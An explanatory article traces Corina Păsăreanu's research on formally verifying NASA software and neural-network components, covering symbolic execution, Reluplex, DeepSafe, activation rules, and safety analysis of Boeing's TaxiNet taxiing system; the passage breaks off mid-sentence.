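# Corina Păsăreanu's research on formal assurance of autonomous systems that use neural networks

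## Before 2017: verifying NASA software, and why neural networks were harder

Corina Păsăreanu is a Romanian-American computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input covered, not only for those tested. She holds posts at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, the engineering contractor KBR, and CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute. She earned her doctorate at Kansas State University in 2001 with a dissertation on abstraction and modular reasoning for software verification, then went to Ames, where she worked on tools for checking flight and rover software. The Association for Computing Machinery named her a 2023 Fellow for her work on symbolic execution and compositional verification.

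The bibliography *Corina Pasareanu* lists at least 226 papers between 1998 and 2026. Deep neural networks (DNNs) first appear in the list in 2017. They are functions that a computer learns from data, and they consist of layers of simple units called neurons. The titles since then concern engineering assurance, specifically whether a vehicle with a learned component is safe and whether code written by AI is secure. Much of this work builds on two methods Păsăreanu had developed for ordinary programs.

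### Symbolic execution

An ordinary test runs a program on one set of values. Symbolic execution, an idea from 1976, runs it on symbols that stand for any values and records the conditions under which a run takes each route through the code. Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008), in *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, explain it with a program that computes the difference between two integers. It fits in three lines:

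```
if x > y then result = x - y
else result = y - x
assert result > 0
```

A test with x = 2 and y = 1 takes the first branch and passes, but it doesn't check the other branch. Symbolic execution instead starts with x = X and y = Y and follows both branches. The path condition is X > Y for the first branch and X ≤ Y for the second. The assertion on the last line then splits each path again, depending on whether the result is above zero.

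| Path condition | Can it occur? | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| X > Y and X − Y > 0 | yes | holds |
| X > Y and X − Y ≤ 0 | no | – |
| X ≤ Y and Y − X > 0 | yes | holds |
| X ≤ Y and Y − X ≤ 0 | yes, when X = Y | fails |

A constraint solver determines which conditions have solutions. Here it finds the bug, since equal inputs give a result of zero. Any solution, such as X = Y = 3, is a test that triggers the failure.

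Păsăreanu and her colleagues built this into a tool, Symbolic PathFinder, and applied it to the onboard abort executive, a prototype component of NASA's flight software that handles mission aborts. Within seconds, the tool generated tests that fully met the developers' coverage target. Random tests fell short of that target, as did handwritten tests that took about 20 hours to produce. Păsăreanu gives different figures in the talk *Symbolic PathFinder*, where she says the manual work took about a week and the tool took under a minute to generate some 200 tests covering all 27 flight rules. The team also ran the tests on a new version of the code and found a subtle bug, and the developers redesigned part of the software.

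Path conditions can also be used to compute the probability of a failure. Suppose two inputs each take 100 equally likely values, and the program fails only when one exceeds 70 and the other exceeds 80. Then 600 (30 × 20) of the 10,000 combinations fail, or 6%. For the abort executive, which has 36 sensor inputs and 3,754 paths, Păsăreanu reports a probability above 0.9999999 that no abort occurs under the expected conditions of use.

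The tool's main weakness is loops, which can create infinitely many paths. It therefore stops at a set depth and does not examine anything beyond that depth.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Flight software has many components that run at the same time. Model checking, which explores every state a system can reach, soon becomes impractical for them, because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The remedy in Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), *Learning to divide and conquer*, is to check the components separately. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also satisfies property P. For two components, M1 and M2, the simplest rule runs:

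1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: M1 satisfies P whenever assumption A holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: M2 satisfies A, with no assumption of its own.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩: M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

Neither check needs the joint states of M1 and M2. In the lectures *Automated Compositional Verification*, Păsăreanu (2012) uses an assumption from spaceflight that a docking maneuver can begin only after the spacecraft has jettisoned its launch abort system.

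Choosing A is the hard part, because step 1 fails if A is too weak and step 2 fails if it is too strong. Engineers used to write assumptions by hand, and the 2008 work automated this with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from yes-or-no queries and counterexamples. The example in the lectures is a small communication channel. An Input component takes in a message, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement, while an Output component emits the message and acknowledges it. The property to prove is that inputs and outputs alternate. The first assumption L* generates allows Output to acknowledge at any time. The model checker then finds a violation: input, send, acknowledge, input, with no output in between. L* revises the assumption to exclude an acknowledgement that directly follows a send. Both checks now succeed, so the property holds for the whole channel.

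Păsăreanu and her colleagues also tried the method on the resource arbiter of the Mars Exploration Rovers, which prevents conflicts such as driving while a camera captures an image. Analyzing one component at a time worked with more than five competing threads, while checking the whole system at that size ran out of memory. Păsăreanu warns that learning the assumption can take a great deal of time and is not always better than checking the whole system directly. The components in these studies were finite-state models, and she did not begin to extend the rule to whole vehicles containing a neural network until 2018.

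### From flight software to neural networks

Aviation supplied a practical reason to care about neural networks. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so no finite number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory for inputs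 that weren't tested.

These are feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers pass in one direction, from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output, and each hidden layer computes

vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Here vᵢ₋₁ holds the values of the previous layer, and training sets the weights Wᵢ and the biases bᵢ. A neuron is on when its output is above zero and off otherwise.

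In the talk *SafeDNN*, Păsăreanu notes that ReLU is equivalent to a conditional statement (if x > 0 then x, else 0), a form familiar to someone with her background. A network is then a program with one branch per neuron, and a list of which neurons are on and which are off serves as a path condition. Once that list is fixed, only linear arithmetic remains. The difficulty is the number of possible lists, since an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

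Networks also fail in a way that ordinary code seldom does. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that makes the network's answer wrong. Local robustness is the absence of such changes around one input. A network F is robust at the point x, with radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The definition compares the network's outputs only with each other, so F is robust at x even if it gives x and every neighbor of x the same wrong label.

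### How Reluplex searches

To prove a property, one uses a solver to search for an input that violates it. The solver either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists, which means the property holds throughout the region being checked.

Guy Katz and four colleagues developed Reluplex at Stanford by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, the value coming in and the value going out. During the search, the outgoing value may temporarily differ from max(0, incoming value), and the algorithm fixes these mismatches one at a time.

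A small network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows how Reluplex works. The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the network's output is their sum. Suppose Reluplex must determine whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and to keep the sum correct it raises the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5. That neuron now violates the ReLU rule, because its incoming value is still zero. Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5, then raises x to match. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs zero. Every constraint holds, so the output can lie in the required range, for example when x = 0.5.

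The search never had to treat a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. When repairs to one neuron keep coming undone, however, Reluplex splits the problem, solving it once with the neuron on and once with it off. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split after five repairs. The solver also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. If the bounds show that a neuron's incoming value must be positive, the neuron is on and no split is needed. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds determined the states of all the rest.

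This let Reluplex solve all eight simple queries in a test on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query, while none of five existing solvers solved more than three. Reluplex had more trouble with harder properties. One of them requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and timed out on four. It also timed out on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the solver's worst-case running time stays exponential however well it does on typical queries.

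Reluplex can also be wrong when it reports a property as proved, because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep these errors small but acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee soundness. Păsăreanu's group has used both Reluplex and Marabou, its successor from Stanford, which handles the same kind of query.

### SafeDNN and the missing specification

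At NASA, Păsăreanu's work on neural networks became a project named SafeDNN (Safety of Deep Neural Networks), which aims to ensure that systems that use DNNs are "safe, robust and interpretable". SafeDNN is part of the Robust Software Engineering group at Ames. She lists the project's members as herself, Divya Gopinath and many students and collaborators. On its page *Robust Software Engineering*, NASA describes autonomy and AI as a new and very important target for the group's assurance work. The NASA record of Gopinath's talk *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks* (2021) lists a NASA contract as the funding and mentions applications to turn advisories for unmanned aircraft and to networks that keep an aircraft on the center line. In the talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Guillaume Brat presents SafeDNN's main tool as part of the research of NASA's System-Wide Safety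 project, which belongs to the agency's aeronautics directorate.

In her SafeDNN talk, Păsăreanu names four obstacles. Networks lack robustness, even when highly accurate. Nobody understands well why a network gives a particular output. Networks lack formal specifications because they learn from examples. They are also very large, often with huge input spaces, so thorough verification does not scale.

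Other researchers made similar complaints. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called networks opaque to human engineers and observed that existing automated techniques, which were not designed for networks, failed on them. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) still described verification as limited to small systems.

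For a formal-methods researcher, the missing specification is a more fundamental problem than scalability, despite the timeouts. Verification checks a system against a statement of what it should do. The abort executive had 27 flight rules to test against. A network that finds a runway in a camera image has no comparable specification, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which images contain a runway. A faster solver would not help, since it would have no postcondition to check. The gap also matters for certification, because the draft European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance that Brat reviews calls for applicants to verify a trained model against its requirements, which someone has to supply.

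ACAS Xu was an easier case, because its inputs are physical quantities and an engineer can say what the network should advise at a given distance and angle. Even so, one property was specified incorrectly. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but Katz and colleagues report that the behavior later turned out to be acceptable. The property did not account for the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.

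Local robustness partly avoids the problem, since it requires no description of a runway, only that nearby inputs get the same label. But it doesn't establish how near the inputs must be, or whether the label was right. In her first papers on neural networks, from 2017 on, Păsăreanu looked for better-founded properties in the training data and in the networks' neurons.

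## 2017 to 2019: safe regions, symbolic execution and rules read from neurons

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used labeled data to decide how large a neighborhood to check and which label is correct inside it. Păsăreanu and Divya Gopinath wrote the paper with Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, two of the developers of Reluplex, among others.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Their main test case was ACAS Xu, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. It works from seven quantities. In its terminology, the drone is the ownship and the other aircraft is the intruder.

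| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's |
| v_own, v_int | the two speeds |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

The developers trained the 45 networks by using one for each combination of nine values of τ and the five possible values of a_prev. The other five quantities are the inputs, and each network's 300 neurons are arranged in six hidden layers of 50.

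### DeepSafe: regions from labeled data

DeepSafe builds on k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into k groups. K-means picks k centers at random, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means does not use labels, so a cluster can contain points with different labels. Gopinath and colleagues set k to the number of labels and rerun k-means inside each mixed cluster until every cluster has a single label. In their toy example of stars and circles, the first pass gives two mixed clusters, and the last gives three clusters of stars and two of circles.

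Each cluster has a center c and a label l. Its radius r is the average distance of its points from the center, because at the maximum distance another label may legitimately begin. The working hypothesis is that every input within r of c truly has the label l. If that is right, any point in the region that the network labels differently is an error. For each wrong label l′, Reluplex then searches for an input x with

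‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

A higher score here means more confidence. (ACAS Xu selects the label with the lowest score, so the comparison is reversed there.) If no such x exists for any l′, the region is safe. If Reluplex can exclude only some wrong labels, the region still has what the authors call targeted robustness against those labels. For a network that reads traffic lights, one might require that it never mistake green for red but tolerate it mistaking green for yellow.

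The small 1 in the formula denotes the L1 norm, which adds up the differences along each axis. It is a compromise, because the team clustered the ACAS Xu data by straight-line distance, the L2 norm, and Reluplex can encode L1 but not L2. A point 3 units away on one axis and 4 on another is at L2 distance 5 and L1 distance 7. The L1 distance is never smaller than the L2 distance, so the L1 ball of radius r lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius. The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its conclusion still holds: any counterexample lies within the cluster, and a proof covers only the part of the cluster inside the L1 ball. That part is small, since in five dimensions an L1 ball has about 5% of the volume of an L2 ball with the same radius.

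The ACAS Xu network under test had about 2.66 million labeled inputs, which formed 7,100 clusters of more than one point. Reluplex ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters, where the hypothesis is most plausible.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| safe against some wrong labels, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| timeout on every label | 3 |
| counterexample found | 6 |

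These add up to 36, and the outcome of the other four is unclear. The networks' developers said that a counterexample was more likely to be a real error if it shared ψ and both speeds with nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. When the team repeated the search with those three values fixed, two of the six clusters had no counterexample. The other four did, including inputs where the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right. Domain experts accepted these as valid errors but considered them borderline or short-range cases of little importance.

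The 18 safe clusters, out of 7,100, cover a small share of the input space, and the team had picked the clusters most likely to pass. If the training data are unrepresentative, a cluster's label can also be wrong and still match the network's output.

The method did much worse on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. For each of the ten densest clusters, Reluplex searched for counterexamples toward each of the nine wrong digits, and it found one in 88 of the 90 checks. In the two exceptions, the wrong digit was the one that scored lowest at the cluster's center.

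### DeepCheck: a network as a program

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses the method Păsăreanu had earlier applied to flight software. Its tool, DeepCheck, translates a ReLU network into an ordinary program with one branch per neuron.

Even a single path condition with one symbolic variable can strain a solver, so DeepCheck runs the program on a real image and stays on the path that image takes. With the on/off status of every neuron fixed, the score of the predicted digit is a linear function of the pixels:

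y = C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … + C₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + constant.

The coefficient Cⱼ is calculated by multiplying the weights along each chain of "on" neurons from pixel j to the output and adding up the products. DeepCheck ranks pixels by importance using the coefficient, its absolute value, or the coefficient times the pixel's value. Neither calculating the coefficients nor ranking the pixels requires a solver.

DeepCheck then uses the ranking to guide a search for attacks. It makes one or two pixels symbolic, keeps the others fixed, and uses the solver Z3 to look for allowed pixel values that preserve the on/off pattern but give another digit the top score.

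Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten MNIST images, one per digit, with a small network that was 92% accurate. In every image, changing a single pixel could alter the network's answer. The images of 2, 3 and 6 each had one such pixel, and the image of 7 had 47. The best ranking, by coefficient times pixel value, put a vulnerable pixel among the top 21 for every image, whereas checking the pixels in order from the top left took up to 516 attempts. For two-pixel attacks, nine of the ten images had a successful pair among their four top-ranked pixels, so the search needed to try at most six pairs for each of those images.

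DeepCheck finds faults but does not prove their absence. It considers only changes that leave every neuron's status unchanged, so it misses any attack that changes a neuron's status. The ranking was tested on ten images and a weak network, which is limited evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

### Activation rules

DeepCheck used one path at a time. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) next looked for a short condition on the neurons that covers many inputs at once. They used this approach in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* to address the problem of the missing specification. The team included Păsăreanu, Hayes Converse of the University of Texas at Austin and Ankur Taly of Google.

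An activation rule is a precondition on a network's neurons that implies a postcondition, such as "the predicted class is 1". In the 2019 paper the precondition lists some neurons as on and some as off, and leaves the rest free. The support of a rule is the number or share of inputs that satisfy it. The paper's example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers:

```
N11 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
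N21 = ReLU( 0.5*N11 - 0.2*N12)
N22 = ReLU(-0.5*N11 + 0.1*N12)
y1  = N21 - N22
y2  = -y1
```

The network predicts class 1 when y1 > y2, which means when y1 is positive. Five inputs show how it behaves:

| Input (x1, x2) | N11 | N12 | y1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1.0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 0.3 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | −0.2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | −0.1 | 2 |

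The rule "N11 on, N12 off" implies class 1. If N12 is off, its output is zero, so N21 receives 0.5·(x1 − x2) and N22 receives −0.5·(x1 − x2). If N11 is on, x1 − x2 is positive, so N21 is on, N22 is off, and y1 = 0.5·(x1 − x2) > 0. "N11 on" alone does not imply class 1. At (4, 3), N11 is 1 and N12 is 7, so N21 is off, N22 is 0.2, and the network predicts class 2.

"N11 on, N12 off" is an input rule, meaning that for each neuron it mentions, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into that one. The inputs that satisfy an input rule always form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. In the first layer, a neuron's incoming value is linear in the inputs, so "on" and "off" are each a linear inequality. Once those statuses are fixed, each first-layer output is either zero or linear, which makes the incoming values of the second layer linear too, and so on through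 the network. For this rule, the region is x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Standard linear programming handles such regions quickly.

Input rules can be very narrow. On a small MNIST network, some held for only one or two training images. A layer rule fixes neurons in a single layer and leaves the earlier ones free. In the example, the layer rule "N21 on, N22 off" for class 1 covers (1, 0) as well as the two inputs the input rule covers. The drawback is that its region in the input space is a union of convex pieces, one for each possible pattern of the earlier neurons.

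The team had two ways to find rules. Greedy relaxation starts from one input and records whether each neuron is on or off for it, then drops these conditions while Reluplex can still prove the postcondition. Starting from (1, −1), it can drop the whole second layer. It cannot also drop the whole first layer, so it restores that layer and tests its neurons one by one. It keeps both conditions, because the rule fails at (4, 3) without the condition on N12, and without the condition on N11 it fails at inputs such as (−1, 0), where both neurons are off and the two scores tie at zero. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the size of the largest layer, or 56 for an ACAS Xu network, but a single call can take hours.

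Learning rules from data takes less computation. The team recorded which neurons in a layer were on for each of many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the class from that record. Each path from the root to a leaf is a candidate rule, and they discarded any path whose inputs had mixed classes. From the five inputs above, the tree yields "N11 on, N12 off". A candidate can fit the data and still be false. Both inputs in the table with N12 off belong to class 1, yet "N12 off" alone does not imply class 1. The team therefore checks each candidate with Reluplex and, if the check fails, adds conditions on more neurons to the rule and tries again.

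Learning the trees took 4.5 minutes on one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 labeled inputs. The best rule for "clear of conflict", at the fifth layer, covered about 109,000 of those inputs, or 28%. Reluplex proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. Gopinath and colleagues also derived 3,600 input rules from the same inputs, and Reluplex proved each in about a minute on average.

They then translated rules back into physical terms. In one case, they found that the advisory was "clear of conflict" at any combination of speeds when the intruder was about nine miles directly behind the ownship and heading almost the opposite way. Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid property and said it was new to them. A specification could contain a statement like this, but the rule holds only for exact values of the distance and both angles, so it covers very little of the input space.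 Proving a rule also shows only how the network behaves, so the experts had to judge whether that behavior was correct.

With a larger MNIST network, the team had the system return a rule's digit and skip the remaining layers whenever an image satisfied that rule at an early layer. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. The team had tested these rules on 5,000 images but had not proved them.

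### Splitting a proof at a layer

A layer rule can also break a hard proof into two easier ones. Suppose A is a condition on the inputs, B is the required output and s is a layer rule:

1. A implies s: every input in the region satisfies the rule. This check needs only the network up to that layer.
2. s implies B: the rule guarantees the output.
3. Therefore A implies B.

The proof has the form of assume-guarantee reasoning, with s as the assumption that connects its two parts. Once Reluplex has proved step 2, other proofs about the same output can reuse it.

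The team tried this on three ACAS Xu properties, each of which requires "clear of conflict" throughout a region of distant encounters.

| Property | Direct proof with Reluplex | With the layer rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | timeout after 12 hours | proved; longest job 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | proved; longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |

The team followed the two steps as written only for the first property. It took two minutes to show that A implies s and five to show that s implies B, after the team had strengthened the rule to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For the other two properties, no single rule covered the region, so the team used the rule to divide the region into many pieces and checked them in parallel. The times for those two are not directly comparable, because the table compares one long run with the slowest of many simultaneous jobs. The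 team also did not test whether dividing the region without the rule would have worked as well.

### How fast verifiers are now

Solvers have since beaten all these times. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest that runs verifiers on common benchmarks and hardware of equal cost in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries, which cover four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The leading tools often needed only a few seconds. The queries include the property on which Reluplex had timed out for four networks in 2017. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck,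 which came second overall, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

This benchmark does not include the three properties from 2019, so the results cannot be compared directly. Still, splitting proofs to save time now matters little for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters. Size alone no longer rules out verification, since α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Other image networks remain hard to verify. The best tool solved 63% of a set of 60 robustness queries that the organizers had chosen to include difficult cases. Most of the competition's image benchmarks still test only local robustness.

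## 2018 to 2025: proving the safety of a whole system that contains a neural network

A proved region or activation rule describes a network's outputs, but safety requirements concern the vehicle's behavior. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed connecting the two with contracts, which specify what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. Engineers would check each component against its contract, using whichever tool suits it, and then combine the contracts by assume-guarantee reasoning.

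Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A network classifies camera images of traffic lights, and the braking system acts on the class. The requirement is that whenever the light is red, the car's velocity reaches zero within three seconds. The proof has two parts:

1. Whenever the network outputs "red", the braking system stops the car within three seconds. A model checker can verify this without the network.
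2. For every image in a region that DeepSafe has proved safe, the network outputs that region's label.

If an image of a red light lies in a proved region labeled "red", the two parts together guarantee that the car stops. There is no guarantee for images outside the proved regions, so the authors call for a run-time guard that detects them and triggers a fail-safe response.

The white paper contains no experiment on the car. Its evidence for the second part comes from ACAS Xu, where the team had by then proved 177 regions, 125 of them against every wrong label. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, while a network that takes a 1000 × 600 color image has 1.8 million. DeepSafe had already failed on almost every check of 784-pixel images of digits. A guard that accepted only proved regions would probably reject most camera images and leave the car in its fail-safe mode.

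### TaxiNet

Yu worked at Boeing, and the group studied a real perception network, TaxiNet, from the company's experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes a color image of 360 × 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the center line of the taxiway, in meters, and its heading relative to that line, in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. Boeing supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the center line, which keeps it on the taxiway, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line.

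Verifying this closed loop directly would require a mathematical description of every image the camera might record at a given position, in any light or weather, and nobody has such a description.

### Replacing the network with probabilities

In February 2023, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. Ravi Mangal was at Carnegie Mellon, and the team also included Gopinath, Yu and Radu Călinescu of the University of York. They first divided the distance from the center line into five bands, from far left to far right, and the heading into three. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images and counted how often each true value led to each output. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. For the heading it reads:

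| True heading | Output: straight | Output: left | Output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035, or 0.675, and "left" with probability 0.304.

The team combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then computed the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, because the size of the chain depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network.

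One failure in this model begins with the aircraft to the right of the center line and pointing right. TaxiNet outputs "center" for the position with probability 0.339 and "left" for the heading with probability 0.107. The model treats these errors as independent, so they occur together with probability 0.036. When both occur, the controller steers further right, and the aircraft turns past 35 degrees.

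To reduce such errors, the team added a run-time guard that checks the values of neurons in TaxiNet's last three hidden layers against activation rules. These rules predict a large error, meaning more than 1 meter in position or 5 degrees in heading. The team used a decision tree to learn the rules from 5,554 other images and did not prove them. TaxiNet made a large error on all 755 of those images that satisfied one rule, which has eight conditions. If a new image satisfies a rule, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after ten rejections in a row.

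| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Correct position band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within three steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Aircraft turns past 35 degrees within three steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The last two rows are calculated from the transition probabilities in the paper's appendix, for an aircraft that starts on the center line and heads straight. The guard more than halves both risks, although it raises accuracy by only a few points. Even the lower risks are far too high for an aircraft, because they grow with every step.

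The counts come from a sample, so the probabilities are uncertain. The team used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final risk. FACT could handle no more than the same three steps within two hours, and only after the team had removed every transition that never occurred in the data.

### When errors persist

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent, representative draws from a fixed distribution. For the Markov chain, they also assume that each error is independent of the one before.

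Suppose, for example, that when the aircraft is left of center, the network outputs "left" for 90 of 100 test images, "center" for 8 and "right" for 2, and that an output of "right" makes the controller steer off the taxiway. If the aircraft is left of center ten times and the errors are independent, the probability that it leaves the taxiway is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

If glare causes the errors and lasts through all ten occasions, either all ten outputs are wrong or none is, and the risk is only 2%. Persistence lowers the risk here because a single wrong output is enough to cause the accident. It raises the risk if the controller can recover from one error. If leaving the taxiway takes two wrong outputs in a row, the risk for a given pair of images is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, when errors are independent. With persistent glare it is 2%, fifty times as high.

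The TaxiNet model resembles the case with recovery, since an aircraft on the center line leaves the taxiway only after at least three wrong commands. Consecutive camera images show nearly the same scene, so errors probably persist from one image to the next, and the calculated 0.9% may well be too low. The reported abort risk for the guard, on the order of one in a million, has the same weakness, because fog or a dirty lens could easily cause ten rejections in a row. The model also assumes that the aircraft does not move while the system takes new images.

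### Assuming the worst of the network

Three months later, the group dropped the error rates and assumed the network could output anything. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) left the camera and network out of the analysis and computed which sequences of network outputs keep the aircraft safe.

They call the result the weakest assumption. For a system M (here the controller and the aircraft's motion) and a safety property P, it is the assumption A such that, for every possible component N,

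M ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

It therefore excludes every unsafe sequence of outputs and no safe one. Păsăreanu had developed the method in 2002 with Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Howard Barringer, for software components whose surroundings were unknown. The 2023 version treats the network as the unknown surroundings of the controller. It works as follows:

1. Model the controller and the motion, allow any network output at each step, and mark the unsafe states.
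2. Working backward, also mark every state from which the aircraft can become unsafe before the network produces another output.
3. Merge states that an observer of the chosen signals cannot tell apart, and mark a merged state as unsafe if any of its members is.
4. Delete the unsafe states. The remaining transitions are the assumption.

In the smallest TaxiNet model, the network has nine possible outputs, one for each combination of three position bands and three headings. Each output makes the controller go straight, turn left or turn right. If the aircraft starts on the center line and the first output makes it turn right, it ends up in the right-hand band, pointing right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. So the next output must be one of the three that lead to a left turn: right of center and pointing right, right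 of center and heading straight, or on the center line and pointing right. The estimated position or heading can be wrong, as long as the resulting command is safe.

The analysis partly supplies the missing specification by deriving the acceptable outputs from the aircraft's needs. For example, three of the nine outputs are acceptable for an image taken between 2.7 and 8 meters right of the center line with the aircraft pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right. Engineers can test or train a network against such conditions, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner was using them to work out requirements for the network.

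The conditions refer to the aircraft's true position, which isn't available to the system during operation. The team therefore also computed an assumption about the network's outputs alone and used it as a run-time monitor. If an output violates the assumption, the system aborts. Using PRISM, the team confirmed that the modeled aircraft never becomes unsafe with this monitor in place. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and motion. With 101 position bands, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. Computing that larger monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

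The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The monitor tracks the aircraft by following its commands from a known starting point. This works because each command in the model has exactly one effect, whereas wind or a slippery surface would make a real aircraft drift. Allowing each command several possible effects would make the assumption stricter. The authors note that an assumption stated over outputs alone can be empty, meaning that no sequence of outputs is guaranteed to be safe.

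The confusion-matrix analysis estimates the aircraft's risk, and that estimate is only as reliable as the test images. The monitor comes with a safety proof that requires no images and holds for any network, even one under attack, provided that aborting is itself safe. The proof does not establish how often the aircraft will have to stop, so the team estimated this from the measured error rates. They found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the taxi run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of TaxiNet. Both analyses depend on hand-written models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and the group left checking those models in hardware simulations to future work.

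### One abstraction for each environment

A single confusion matrix averages over conditions in which a network may behave very differently. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Christopher Watson and Rajeev Alur, of the University of Pennsylvania, worked with Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Mangal to build a separate matrix for each condition. They sorted TaxiNet's images by lighting and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

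They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario, and they summarize it by a vector b and a matrix A. The entries of b are the probabilities of becoming unsafe from each starting state, and the entries of A are the probabilities of ending in each safe state. One scenario followed by another has the summary

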